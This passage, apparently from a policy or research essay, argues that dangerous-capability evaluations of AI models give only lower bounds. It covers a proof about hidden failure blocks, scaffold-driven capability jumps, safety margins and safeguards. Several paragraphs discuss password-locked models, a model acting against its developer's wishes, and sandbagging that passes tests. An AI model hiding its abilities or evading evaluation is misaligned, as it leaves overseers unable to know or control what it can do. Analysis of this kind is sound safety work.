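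No such guarantee is possible for the worst case. Wu and colleagues prove this for simple programs that take a string of n bits and either succeed or fail. A program might work on every input except one block of consecutive values. With 40 bits, there are about 1.1 trillion inputs. If the block contains 270,000 of them and its position is random, a million tests will miss it at least 75% of the time. The program fails on about one input in four million, so the tests would give an excellent estimate of its average error rate, but a tester who missed the block could not tell the program from one that never fails.

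Limiting the size of the program does not help, because describing a block takes only two comparisons. The tester needs a reason to think that behaviour on tested inputs reveals behaviour on untested ones. In an example from Wu and colleagues where the tester has such a reason, the program can only report whether the number of ones in a chosen set of positions is odd or even. Any wrong program of this type is wrong on exactly half of all inputs, so a few random tests will expose it.

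In a test for dangerous abilities, the hidden block would consist of prompts on which the model succeeds. The proof means that failures on other prompts cannot guarantee that no such prompts exist. It does not show that real language models contain such blocks, and Wu and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that similar limits apply to neural networks. The proof also leaves open whether training or examining the model could provide better guarantees, since its assumptions exclude both. When training on a few examples improves performance across a whole subject, as it did in password-locked models, the tasks are probably related in a way that makes tests more informative. But this evidence comes from particular models and is much weaker than a proof.

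### Safety margins and repeated tests

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. Their best example is a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit a common type of memory error in programs. The model initially succeeded on 5% of the test cases. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model succeeded on 71% when given one attempt and on all of them when given several.

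A defender of the current rules can reply that regulators do not need proof, because a developer can estimate the model's ability, add a safety margin for what the testers missed, and test again when circumstances change. The Code follows this approach. Companies must update their reports if new tools, further training or more computing power materially change what a model can do, or if better evaluation methods cast doubt on the earlier assessment. They must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

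This reply works best when the concern is misuse of a model that the developer keeps on its own servers. If someone finds a better scaffold, the developer can repeat its tests, add safeguards or withdraw the model. The original estimate only has to hold until then. The reply works poorly for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot take back the copies.

The size of the margin is harder to justify. In the Naptime example, a developer that allowed for a tenfold increase would have expected a score of at most 50%. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have, but an average gain on other tasks is weak evidence of the largest gain on a dangerous one. Developers could base their margins on experience by recording how far each model's score rose after release. The Code mentions the historical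 accuracy of similar assessments as a factor to consider, and METR's suggestion that a second team try to beat the first would provide the same kind of data. Even a margin based on a long record might be too small if a new method improved many abilities at once.

Some companies also use margins to predict the next model's abilities. They look for weaker "precursor" abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones and give the company time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap between precursor and dangerous abilities may be smaller than expected, or that both may appear together. More frequent tests help only in the first case.

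Repeated testing protects least against a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes. Barnett and Thiergart argue that such a model might use abilities that no evaluator found, because its behaviour does not depend on what users manage to elicit. It might also cause harm during training or internal use, before pre-release tests. Testing during development would shorten the time the model goes untested, but a model that sandbagged consistently could pass those tests too.

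A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous ability can instead assume that the model has it and rely on safeguards. Some companies' frameworks specify the safeguards for each capability threshold, while others include a second assessment once safeguards are in place. The developer then no longer needs to show that the model lacks the ability, but must show that users cannot get past the safeguards. The evidence for this is again mostly a record of failed attempts, in this case attempts to get past them.
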